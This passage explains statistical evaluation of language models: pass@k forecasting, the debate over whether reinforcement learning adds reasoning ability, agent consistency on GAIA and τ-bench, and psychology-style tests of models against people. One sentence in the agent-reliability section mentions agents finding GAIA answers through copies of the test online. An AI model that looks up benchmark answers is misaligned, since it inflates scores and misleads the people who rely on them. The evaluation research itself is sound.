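Kazdan and colleagues therefore give more runs to hard items. Their program repeatedly picks the item that looks hardest, breaking ties by choosing the one with the fewest attempts so far. For a simpler estimator, they show that the best number of runs for an item with success rate p is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k − 1)). At k = 100, an item with a 1 percent success rate should get about 4,000 times as many runs as one with a 10 percent rate, because the model will almost certainly solve the easier item within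 100 attempts.

Kazdan and colleagues compared their forecasts with 10,000 actual runs per item, and the forecasts were at least as accurate as those of older methods for every model, budget and k they tried. The uneven sampling helped a lot in invented data with a few very hard items, but they could not isolate its benefit in the real data. The method assumes independent attempts with a fixed success rate, so it doesn't apply to a model that reads its own error messages and tries again.

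With 256 runs per item, a success rate of 1 in 1,000 and a rate of 1 in 100,000 will both usually produce no successes. At k = 4,096, however, the first gives a pass@k of 98 percent and the second 4 percent. No curve fitting can recover this difference from the data, so a forecast that far out depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Pass@k at large k became the main evidence in a dispute about what reasoning models learn from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this common training method, the model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This clearly raises the average score, but it is less clear whether the model learns to solve new problems or only becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

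Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning with their base models, the same models before that training. They tested both on math, programming and visual problems, with up to k = 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, in one case by nearly 30 points. As k grew, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a math and science benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

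For example, a base model might have a success rate of 0.1 on each of two items. If training raises one rate to 0.9 and lowers the other to 0, the average score rises from 10 to 45 percent, but pass@64 falls from 99.9 to 50 percent.

Yue and colleagues looked for new solutions in several other ways and found few. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved almost all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, though this check covered only two problems. During one training run, the average score on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 kept falling. Raising the trained model's temperature to make its answers as varied as the base model's recovered only part of the loss. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did raise the whole curve.

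They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more often but adds no fundamentally new ones. This conclusion depends on treating one success in many attempts as evidence of an ability. They acknowledge that if k, the number of attempts, were astronomically large, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, but they reply that k = 128 or 1,024 is well within practical reach.

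### Lucky guesses

If only the final answer is scored, a model given a thousand attempts can succeed by luck. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random on each attempt would have an average score of 0.1 percent but a pass@1,024 of 64 percent. Models don't guess uniformly, but a base model could get some right answers at large k by faulty reasoning.

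Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind every correct answer to grade-school math problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 percent of runs. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On similarly hard AIME problems, the base model had a sound solution to 5 of the 6 that they could judge, and the trained model to 4 of 6. The curves also crossed in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

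In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked the reasoning on a much larger scale and reached a different conclusion. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a run as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) The estimator is the same as before, except that c is now the number of runs that pass both checks. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, and had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each solution several times.

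The base model caught up when only final answers were graded, as it had for Yue and colleagues. When the reasoning had to be correct too, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on math problems with whole-number answers was a poor match for Minerva's physics problems.

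They also explain why rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, and the model reasons soundly in 30 percent of its attempts. Sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 percent of the time, and faulty reasoning 20 percent of the time. The average reward is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Sound attempts earn 0.49 more than this on average and faulty ones 0.21 less, so training favors sound reasoning. The argument fails on any problem where a faulty shortcut gets the right answer more often than sound reasoning does.

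The strength of the AIME evidence depends on the judge. At k = 1,024, a problem counts as solved if the judge approves even one solution. A judge that sometimes approves faulty reasoning would help the base model, which produces more of it, while one that rejects sound but untidy solutions would hurt the base model, because its sound solutions are rare. Wen and colleagues reported results under lenient, majority and strict voting rules and read some of the hardest cases themselves, which reduces the risk of such errors affecting the result but doesn't remove it.

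*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) adds a small piece of evidence against the lucky-guess explanation. In a hand-checked random sample, most correct answers had valid reasoning, particularly at larger values of k. Lucky guesses probably explain some of the base models' success on the AIME, but they don't explain the programming results well.

### Longer training and other tasks

Another reply is that the trained models needed longer training or more varied problems. Yue and colleagues left open whether models from larger training runs would overtake the base model. Wen and colleagues cite several papers that suggest they might, including one on ProRL, whose developers attributed earlier failures to short training in a single field.

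*Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked pass@1,024 during reinforcement learning of a trillion-parameter model. Pass@1,024 rose early and then leveled off, while the average score kept climbing. The developers take this to mean that training first makes new problems solvable and later only makes the model more reliable on them. If so, an experiment could support either side depending on when it stopped.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) looked at items that the base model had failed in all 256 runs. Some became solvable during training, but a growing number of others stopped being solvable. Some of the failed items would look newly solvable even without training, because 256 failures rule out only success rates above about 1.2 percent. An item with a success rate of 0.3 percent fails 256 times in a row nearly half the time, and the base model would then have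 a 54 percent chance of solving it at least once in another 256 runs. In a separate experiment in the same paper, training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, which is harder to explain by chance.

With software agents, the curves can cross in the opposite direction from the one Yue and colleagues found. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the trained agent scored slightly lower than the base agent on one category of tool-using tasks at k = 1, with 33.5 percent against 36.3 percent. It moved ahead at around k = 4 and led by 81 percent to 77 percent at k = 64. However, this is only a four-point lead in one category of tasks.

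### When the curves really cross

Many of these comparisons use small tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised its average score by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. It concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do. The test had only 30 problems, so the drop in pass@64 amounts to one problem, from 20 solved to 19.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, sets a stricter standard. Both models must answer the same problems, and the trained one must be significantly ahead at some smaller k and significantly behind at some larger k. Yang's method calculates a confidence band for the whole curve of differences, resampling by problem, because pass@20 and pass@21 come from the same runs and their errors are correlated, which makes separate error bars at each k inadequate.

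Yang tested nine publicly available trained models at the usual limits on answer length. Yue and colleagues had used four of them. Only one of the nine met the standard, by a narrow margin, and none did after a correction for the number of models tested.

The length limit mattered a great deal. Base models tend to write longer, less focused solutions, so a limit cuts off more of them before they reach a final answer, and those count as wrong. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B with its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three limits.

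| Limit in tokens | Base model's answers cut off | Trained model's answers cut off | Do the curves cross? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | No |
| About 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Yes, but chance could explain it |
| About 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Yes, significantly |

A tester who used only the shortest limit would have concluded that the base model never catches up.

Yang then gave four trained models and their base models 1,060 competition problems that DeepScaleR had not seen in training, with 128 attempts per problem and the longest limit. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell significantly behind their base model, starting between about 10 and 60 attempts. One of them was ProRL, the example of long training, so training for longer does not always prevent the loss. The two models with 7 billion parameters showed no significant loss within 128 attempts, but they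 might with more.

Yang found that training can have opposite effects on problems the base model solved equally often. This is more uneven than the usual explanation for a crossing, which is that training makes easy problems easier and hard problems harder. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in exactly 14 of 128 runs. After training, ProRL solved one of them in 105 of 128 runs and the other in none. This was not luck, because when Yang split the runs into halves, the trained model solved the first problem 53 times out of 64 in one half and 52 in the other.

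Uneven changes in success rates across problems can lower pass@k even when the average success rate stays the same. Suppose two problems each have a success rate of 0.01, which gives a pass@256 of 92 percent. If training moves one rate to 0.02 and the other to 0.0001, the average rate hardly changes, but average pass@256 falls to 51 percent, because the first problem's pass@256 was already close to its maximum while the second's drops nearly to zero.

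In Yang's data, training improved average performance on the hard problems. The loss at large k came from 2 to 3 percent of the problems that the base model could solve. On these, the trained model nearly always finished its answer properly but kept giving the same wrong one. Even when Yang supplied up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, the model failed on most of these problems.

In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) suggests how training loses rare solutions. Training draws only a few attempts at each problem. If the success rate is 1 percent, all eight of eight attempts will fail 92 percent of the time, leaving no success to reward, and the solution may disappear before training has reinforced it. In a study of 3,000 problems, ordinary training lost many such solutions, while a version that kept the model close to its original behavior on risky problems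 preserved them.

Yang also trained several versions of one small model and ran them 4,096 times on each of 3,000 new problems. All four versions trained with reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. A version trained on written solutions stayed ahead throughout, which agrees with what Yue and colleagues found for distillation.

The effect Yue and colleagues described occurs, at least in small models, but many published crossings are too uncertain to count as evidence for it. Their broader claim, that reinforcement learning adds nothing new, is harder to defend after the 2026 results. Training appears to make some problems solvable and others unsolvable, and pass@k measures only the net change.

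### How consistent agents are

All-k success matters most for agents, which may send money or delete files before anyone checks their work. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more accurate. Their study covered 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs, according to the university's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and dated from early 2024 to late 2025.

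The agents made five attempts at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

Accuracy rose steadily over 18 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly, moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Overall reliability here is an average of how consistent an agent is between runs, how well its stated confidence matches its results, and how well it copes with faults and rewording.

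The part closest to all-k success is outcome consistency, which measures whether an agent gets the same result on a task every time. The preprint had a mistake in it. Its formula divided one estimate of the variance by another that was always smaller when the results were mixed, so any task with both successes and failures scored 0. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the error and gives the corrected formula, where p is the share of successful runs:

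consistency = (2p − 1)²

With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the results agree, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if two do. Even this scale slightly overstates consistency. Five runs can't split evenly, so model A from the start of this section would average 0.2 instead of 0. Model B would score 1.

On the corrected scale, the 15 agents in the tracker range from 0.55 to 0.87. Two runs of the same task end differently about 28 percent of the time for the least consistent agent and 8 percent for the most consistent. The least consistent agent has an accuracy of 50.3 percent, which puts it roughly midway between models A and B. Another agent scores 0.80 with an accuracy of only 16.7 percent, mainly because it repeatedly fails the same tasks. High consistency is therefore little reason to choose an agent unless its accuracy is also high.

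The final version of the study added newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The newer models were clearly more accurate than earlier ones, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The researchers also blocked several ways for agents to find GAIA's answers, such as copies of the test on the web. An agent that looks up the answer every time would seem both accurate and consistent.

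Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 wherever they could, but reasoning models don't allow this, so those ran at their developers' default settings. This makes old and new models harder to compare, because some of the difference in their consistency may come from the settings. They also note that results at temperature 0 may overstate how consistent an agent would be at a higher temperature.

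Rewording the instructions affected agents more than tool errors did. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task and divided each agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original, counting any ratio above 1 as 1. The ratios in the tracker range from 0.76 to 0.96, while most agents scored close to 1 when tools returned errors. The losses were larger on GAIA than on τ-bench. They suggest that an agent on the open web may respond to a slightly different request with a completely different search, while τ-bench allows only a few sensible actions. Because the cap removes gains but keeps losses, chance alone would pull these ratios somewhat below 1.

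Five runs per task are enough to compare agents over many tasks, but not to show that an agent is safe to run unsupervised. An agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time has only a 37 percent chance of handling 100 customers without a mistake. Raising that chance to 95 percent would require a failure rate of about 1 in 2,000. By the 3/n rule, a tester would have to see nearly 6,000 runs without a failure to be confident that the rate is that low.

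## Cognitive experiments on models and the comparison with people

A model's success rate is easier to interpret next to that of people who answered the same questions. Psychologists have published human results from decades of experiments, and many researchers now give these experiments to language models. The comparison is difficult, partly because experimenters worded the questions for people, and partly because a hundred runs of one model are not equivalent to answers from a hundred people.

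### Turning an experiment into a prompt

A psychological experiment usually compares conditions that differ in one respect. The reasoning, which Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) describe in *Machine Psychology*, is that a test-taker with a certain ability should behave differently from one without it. This works only if nothing else could produce the behavior expected of a test-taker with the ability, so the experimenter needs control conditions that rule out easier ways to reach the right answer.

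The Winograd Schema Challenge tests everyday knowledge. In one item, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too small, and the test-taker has to say what is too small. By 2020, models got more than 90 percent of such items right. *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology* (Ivanova, 2024) describes how later researchers deleted half of each sentence, so that the remaining text no longer determined the answer. Models still chose the expected answer more often than chance, so word associations explained part of their success.

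Ivanova advises against using famous items, even with a word or two changed, because they probably appear many times in a model's training data. Hagendorff and colleagues recommend keeping an experiment's structure but changing its wording, characters and order of events. They also recommend testing many versions of each task and shuffling the answer options. Ivanova adds that people and models should get the same instructions, and that researchers should try the exact items on people instead of assuming people would do well.

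In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use software to match the instructions for people and models. They converted 258 experiments from 100 papers into a common file format. A program turns each file into a web page for human participants and a prompt for models, with the same materials and response options. They then ran 50 models ten times on each trial.

The same test can be a different task for people than for models. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks. The models repeated lists of nine digits correctly 75 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for people. But people had to remember the digits, while the models still had them in the context, so Hou and colleagues don't treat the result as a measure of memory.

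### Conclusions that changed with the prompt

In 2023, the psychologists Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz published an early set of such experiments on GPT-3. In one, the player chooses between two slot machines after seeing four earlier payouts. With one play left, the player should pick the machine that looks better, but with six left, it can help to try the less familiar machine first. People tend to explore in early rounds and then settle on the better machine, but Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3 did not. They used a single prompt, which made the model name a machine immediately.

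In *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities*, Loya, Sinha and Futrell (2023) repeated this experiment with three OpenAI models, three temperatures and several prompts. They measured regret, which is the better machine's payout minus the chosen machine's payout. With a changed prompt, even the GPT-3 model that Binz and Schulz had tested showed regret falling over the six rounds, as it does for people. Changing the prompt had more effect than changing the temperature. A hint to compare the machines' average payouts made GPT-3.5 do better than people, while a hint to pick the less-tried machine made it do worse than choosing at random.

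The original finding therefore described GPT-3 with one particular prompt. The new result is similarly limited, because GPT-3.5 behaved most like people with a prompt that mentioned thinking step by step but left no room to do so, and Loya and colleagues found this match only after trying several prompts. They also tested only one of Binz and Schulz's tasks.

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, built varied prompts into the method from the start. Their software, CognitivEval, combines three paraphrases of the instructions with ten layouts, which makes 30 versions of each experiment. They used it to run five classic experiments on six open-weight models.

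In one of these, the flanker task, the participant responds to the middle letter of a string and ignores its neighbors. When the neighbors correspond to the opposite response, people are right 93 to 96 percent of the time, but the models averaged about 40 to 60 percent over the 30 versions. One badly worded prompt can't explain a gap that large. De Langis and colleagues did not let the models reason first, because people have to answer within a fraction of a second, so the result may not apply to models that do reason first.

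The ranking of the models was less stable. When either Qwen2-7B or Llama-3.1-8B led by at least 10 percentage points with one prompt, there was a 16 percent chance that the other would lead by at least 10 points with a different prompt. Some of these reversals may be due to chance. The flanker task had only 32 strings per prompt, so run-to-run variation alone could give each score a standard error of up to √(0.25/32), or about 9 points.

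Hou and colleagues found that when models always made the same bet on their answers, this mostly reflected a preference for an answer label. Each model judged whether a string of letters followed a hidden rule, then bet one or two sweets on its judgment. Thirty-seven of the 54 models always made the same bet, as though they couldn't distinguish their good answers from their bad ones. Hou and colleagues then labeled the bets A and B and swapped the labels. Of the 51 models in this second test, 30 chose the same letter at least 90 percent of the time, whichever bet it stood for.

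Repeating a prompt can also change a conclusion. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave twelve classic reasoning problems to seven models from 2023, ten times each. The same model would often solve a problem in one run and reason illogically in the next. Most of the errors were not typical human ones. Of the seven models, GPT-3.5 made the typical human error most often, in 22 percent of its answers, but it made other errors twice as often. A researcher who ran each problem only once could have seen a human-like error and concluded that the model shared the human bias.

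### False beliefs and transparent bags

The longest-running debate over such experiments is about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Psychologists often test it in children with false-belief stories. In some, a character sees a closed container with a misleading label, and the child has to say what the character thinks is inside. In others, someone moves an object while the character is out of the room, and the child has to say where the character will look for it.

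The psychologist Michal Kosinski wrote 40 new stories, 20 of each type, and compared models' results with children's. Early on, a version of GPT-3.5 got 93 percent right, which *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) compares to the level of a nine-year-old. But in the full study, published in 2024 and covering eleven models, GPT-4, a stronger model, reached only about the level of a six-year-old.

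*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) points out that a test-taker might pass false-belief stories simply by assuming that the character is always wrong. Kosinski therefore added matching stories in which the character's belief is true, and made the scoring stricter, so that a model had to get all eight versions of a story right to solve a task. The GPT-3.5 model solved 20 percent of the tasks under this rule, and GPT-4 solved 75 percent. The rule resembles all-k success. A model with an independent 82 percent chance on each version would get all eight right only about 20 percent of the time.

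In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to Kosinski's stories that should have changed the answer. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that the character would believe it contained chocolate. Ullman argues that researchers should be skeptical by default and that such failures should outweigh a high average score.

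*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) includes Kosinski's account of the exchange, in which Ullman took two of the 40 tasks and wrote eight true-belief stories that the model failed. Hand-picked failures can show that an ability isn't general, but they can't show how often it fails. To measure that, a tester would have to make the same change to all 40 stories and run each one several times.

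The failures also have more than one possible cause. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-container story step by step to find out where models went wrong. Their results suggest that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. That would be a gap in common sense about containers as much as in reasoning about beliefs.

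### Fifteen chats and 1,907 people

Ullman's argument assumes that people would easily handle the altered stories. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, tested this assumption with 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. The GPT models also did badly, as Ullman had found, but failing a story that people also fail is poor evidence that a model lacks a human ability.

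This check was part of a larger study with 1,907 human participants. In the main part, Strachan and colleagues gave five theory-of-mind tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B in 15 separate chats each, and to about 50 people per test. Four of the tests were already public, so they wrote new items with the same logic for those four. GPT-4 did no worse on the new items, so memorization probably doesn't explain its scores.

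On the standard false-belief stories, all three models and the people were nearly perfect. GPT-4 did better than people at recognizing irony, understanding hints and explaining characters' behavior in a set of "strange stories". It did clearly worse only on the test of noticing a faux pas. In one story from that test, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer is no.

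GPT-4 correctly identified that Jill would feel hurt, but it usually answered that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew. When Strachan and colleagues instead asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't, GPT-4 got every item right. The new question leaves room for doubt, so it isn't quite a paraphrase, but the results show that GPT-4 could make the inference and had tended not to commit to it. Asking the original question in more chats would only have measured the misleadingly low score more precisely.

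Llama 2, by contrast, beat people on the original faux pas test, with a perfect score in all but one chat. But the correct answer to the key question was always no, so a model that always assumed the speaker didn't know would also get full marks. Strachan and colleagues then varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, and found that Llama 2's advantage was illusory.

The 15 chats were independent of each other, but the items within a chat were not, because the model saw them one after another in the same context. GPT-3.5 made more errors on the early irony items than on the later ones. Giving each item a fresh context would have removed this effect, but the procedure would then have differed from the one used with people, who also see the items in sequence.

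### Theory of mind in newer models

These results all come from models that are now several generations old. In 2026, Hou and colleagues tested 54 open-weight models on Strachan's false-belief stories. The models averaged 77 percent, compared with 98 percent for people. Many of them were small, however, and only two of the nine with at least 27 billion parameters scored below the human average. Between 16 and 34 models had a perfect score, depending on how the team presented the stories. Each model gave one answer per question at temperature 0, so the study can't show how stable those answers were. The stories were also public by then, and the team didn't check whether they were in the models' training data.

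Leading models still respond differently from people on harder tests, where answers are on a scale instead of right or wrong. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, pirates walk straight to the spot where they dig for treasure, passing close to a map without picking it up. People infer that the pirates already knew where the treasure was, and rate their knowledge at 82 out of 100 on average. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 28 and GPT-5.2 averaged 36. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 80 to 85 in some runs and 20 to 30 in others, so an average would not represent any of its answers.

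Wu and colleagues chose this example because the disagreement was severe, so it isn't typical. GPT-5.2 also misread the experiment's picture, describing the pirates as making a detour to get the map, so its low rating may come from a failure of vision.

A correct answer can also have an unexpected cause. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found components in Qwen2.5-14B that track mismatches between a representation and the current state of the world. These components responded both to false beliefs and to photographs that no longer matched the scene, which involve no one's point of view. The model seems to pass false-belief tests partly through a general way of detecting mismatches, although it may also have processes specific to beliefs.

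### Can 100 runs stand for 100 people?

A model's answers may vary much less than people's, even when the averages match. Molenaar's argument about groups and individuals gives a reason to expect this, and several recent studies have measured it.

Wu and colleagues compared the variation among repeated runs at a temperature of 1 with the variation among people answering the same item. GPT-5.2 showed 72 percent of human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38 percent, Gemma 4 14 percent and Claude Opus 10 percent. In one experiment, participants saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 and judged whether 41 was likely to come from the same source. Only two of 11 people answered yes, but all three models shown answered yes in every run, on the grounds that all the numbers were odd.

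Raising the temperature doesn't necessarily help. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) studied how "even" and "only" affect what readers infer. "Even Mike can bake a cake" suggests that Mike isn't very able, while "Only Mike can bake a cake" suggests that he is. They asked 108 people to rate the ability of the person in each sentence from 1 to 5, and ran each prompt 20 times on Llama 3.3 70B.

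The model showed the same pattern as people, but more extreme. People gave "only" sentences an average of 4.31, while the model gave them a 5 in every run. In a follow-up on some of the sentences, its answers stayed very stable at every temperature from 0 to 2. If nearly all the probability is on one answer, the others remain unlikely even at a temperature of 2.

In other cases, a higher temperature does produce variety, but not the kind found in people. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, used a word-association task, in which participants see a cue word and give the first word that comes to mind. They compared 100 people per cue with 100 runs of three models on 490 cues. The last column of the table shows how typical the answers were of people. It gives how many standard deviations more popular an answer was among people, on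 average, than the average human answer to the same cue.

| Respondents | Temperature | Different answers per cue | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 38.4 | 1.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 6.8 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

At a temperature of 2, Mistral gave almost as many different answers as people did, and Llama gave slightly fewer, but both models' answers had become much less typical. Qwen's answers hardly varied. For the cue "beach", 47 percent of people answered "sand", while Qwen gave that answer in all 100 runs at a temperature of 1. Rodriguez and colleagues compare Qwen to a single typical person who always gives the most common answer. A tester could raise Mistral's temperature until it gave exactly as many different answers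 as people, but many of those answers would be words that few or no people had given.

### The case for simulated respondents

Some researchers still want to use models in place of survey respondents or experimental participants, with good reason. Model runs are cheap and quick, so a researcher could try many versions of an experiment before paying people to take part in one.

Models sometimes match people's average answers closely. Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of their experiments with 521 new people. In three of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average answers matched the original participants' averages slightly better than the averages of the 30 to 50 new people did. They measured the match with R², the square of the correlation between the two sets of averages, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship. Over all 15 experiments, R² averaged 0.84 for the new people and 0.62 for Gemini. In Gemini's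 two worst experiments, its R² was 0.15 and 0.21, compared with 0.82 and 0.92 for the new people. Gemini's results varied widely even among experiments on the same topic, so a researcher without human data can't easily tell whether its averages are close to people's.

More runs won't close this gap. When Wu and colleagues increased the runs of Gemma 4 from 5 to 50, its R² stayed at 0.48 or 0.49. Training a model on human answers doesn't reliably help either. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on data from psychological experiments, scored 0.42 on the text experiments, while the ordinary chat version of the same model scored 0.48.

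Asking a model directly how people's answers will be distributed predicts their disagreement better than sampling the model's own answers. Wu and colleagues asked models to estimate what share of people would give each answer, then measured the distance from the human distribution, where 0 is a perfect match. For Gemini on text experiments, the median distance was 0.29 with ten sampled runs and 0.11 with a direct estimate. Two random halves of the human participants differed by about 0.05. A direct estimate is a forecast of human answers, so researchers can check it against real data.

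Models can also help explain people's answers without replacing human participants. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes a study by Trott and colleagues, who used GPT-3 to measure how strongly the wording of a false-belief story favors each possible ending. If this measure fully predicted people's answers, exposure to language might be enough to explain how people pass the test. If what the character had seen still affected people's answers after accounting for the wording, something besides exposure to language would have to contribute.

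### Entering runs as participants

A more basic mistake is to treat each run as a separate person in a significance test. For example, Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Partially Primed in Pronoun Interpretation*, repeated experiments on how people interpret pronouns. They simulated 24 "participants" for each of two experiments by running GPT-3.5 at random temperatures between 0.2 and 1. For a third experiment, where the answers varied less, they used 60 to get enough data for the analysis. But all 60 runs came from one model, so they amount to repeated answers from a single participant. Lam and colleagues also gave the model different names and nationalities, but this made its answers no more diverse than changing the temperature did.

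Adding runs can make a trivial difference statistically significant. Suppose a model's average rating on a five-point scale is 3.00 with one version of an instruction and 3.02 with another, and single runs have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 1,000 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0045, so the gap of 0.02 is more than four standard errors. If people's ratings had a standard deviation of 1, a researcher would need about 39,000 people per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the same gap.

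The small variation between runs also distorts effect sizes. A common measure, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the individual scores. Park and colleagues repeated an experiment in which people judge a cheaper gift as more generous than a more expensive one if the cheaper gift is expensive for its type. The effect had a d of 0.78 in a large human study and 9.25 in GPT-3.5. If the difference between the averages was the same in both, the standard deviation of the model's scores was about a twelfth of the human one. In six of the 14 studies that Park and colleagues tried to repeat, the model's answers varied so little that they couldn't carry out the planned analysis.

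A standard t-test can also go wrong when it compares runs with people directly. Suppose 50 people average 75 points with a standard deviation of 10, and 1,000 runs of a model average 76 with a standard deviation of 1. The usual test assumes that both groups have the same variance and estimates it by pooling the two samples, so the 1,000 runs dominate the estimate. The standard error is then 0.34, which makes the one-point gap look highly significant. With separate variances, the standard error is √(100/50 + 1/1,000) ≈ 1.41, and the gap is well within the range of chance.

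Even a correct test of this kind supports a conclusion about only one model. When Strachan and colleagues treated 15 chats with GPT-4 as 15 observations, they could validly conclude that GPT-4 scored below the average person on the original faux pas questions. More chats would not have supported a conclusion about language models in general, which requires a sample of models. Related models may share weaknesses, so Hou and colleagues, whose 54 models belong to only 23 families, resampled whole families to calculate their confidence intervals. Models from different companies can also be alike. Wu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to match people well or badly on the same experiments.

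### What a fair comparison needs

The researcher should first write new items and test them all on people, including every altered version. People and models should get the same instructions and answer options, and the researcher should report any remaining differences, such as a time limit for people or a list that stays in the model's context. The researcher should present each item in several wordings, with the answer labels in different orders, and run each wording several times. Control items should show whether a model always gives the same kind of answer, as Llama 2 did on the faux pas test.

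In the analysis, the model counts as one test-taker. Its runs estimate its own average, and the human data show how much people differ. In the example above, a researcher could report that the model's average of 76 is a tenth of a standard deviation above the human average. If human scores follow a bell curve, that puts the model ahead of about 54 percent of people. Adding runs makes the estimate of the model's average more precise but doesn't move it further from the human average. The uncertainty about people shrinks only when more people take the test.

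## What a success rate says about a capability

Suppose a model solves an algebra problem in 70 of 100 runs. The confidence interval from earlier, 0.61 to 0.79, covers only the model's success rate with the tested prompt and settings. It doesn't show whether the model could do better with a different prompt or whether it can do algebra. The interval would be the same if a better prompt raised the rate to 95 percent, or if the model had memorized the problem and failed whenever someone changed the numbers.

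People who quote test scores usually want to know what a model could do at its best, or whether it has the skill the test is named after. Sampling error has little bearing on either question. The answers depend on what a capability is, which researchers still dispute.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. A student can do well on a test by cheating, or know the material and do badly because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, so that the term can apply to models without assuming that they know things as people do. They complain that researchers mostly use the distinction in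 one direction, suspecting a trick when a model scores well but taking a bad score as proof that it lacks the ability.

In a grammar test by Hu and Frank, a tester can ask a model which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or can compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences. Models often show better grammar in the comparison, because the question also requires them to judge sentences, which is a separate skill. Similarly, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may be unable to answer a false-belief test in the required format but still give the right ending a higher probability.

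Too little computation can also cause a failure. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that refines its internal state over a variable number of rounds before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars but needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. Given this same sentence, the same model favored "jars" after a few rounds and "glow sticks" after more.

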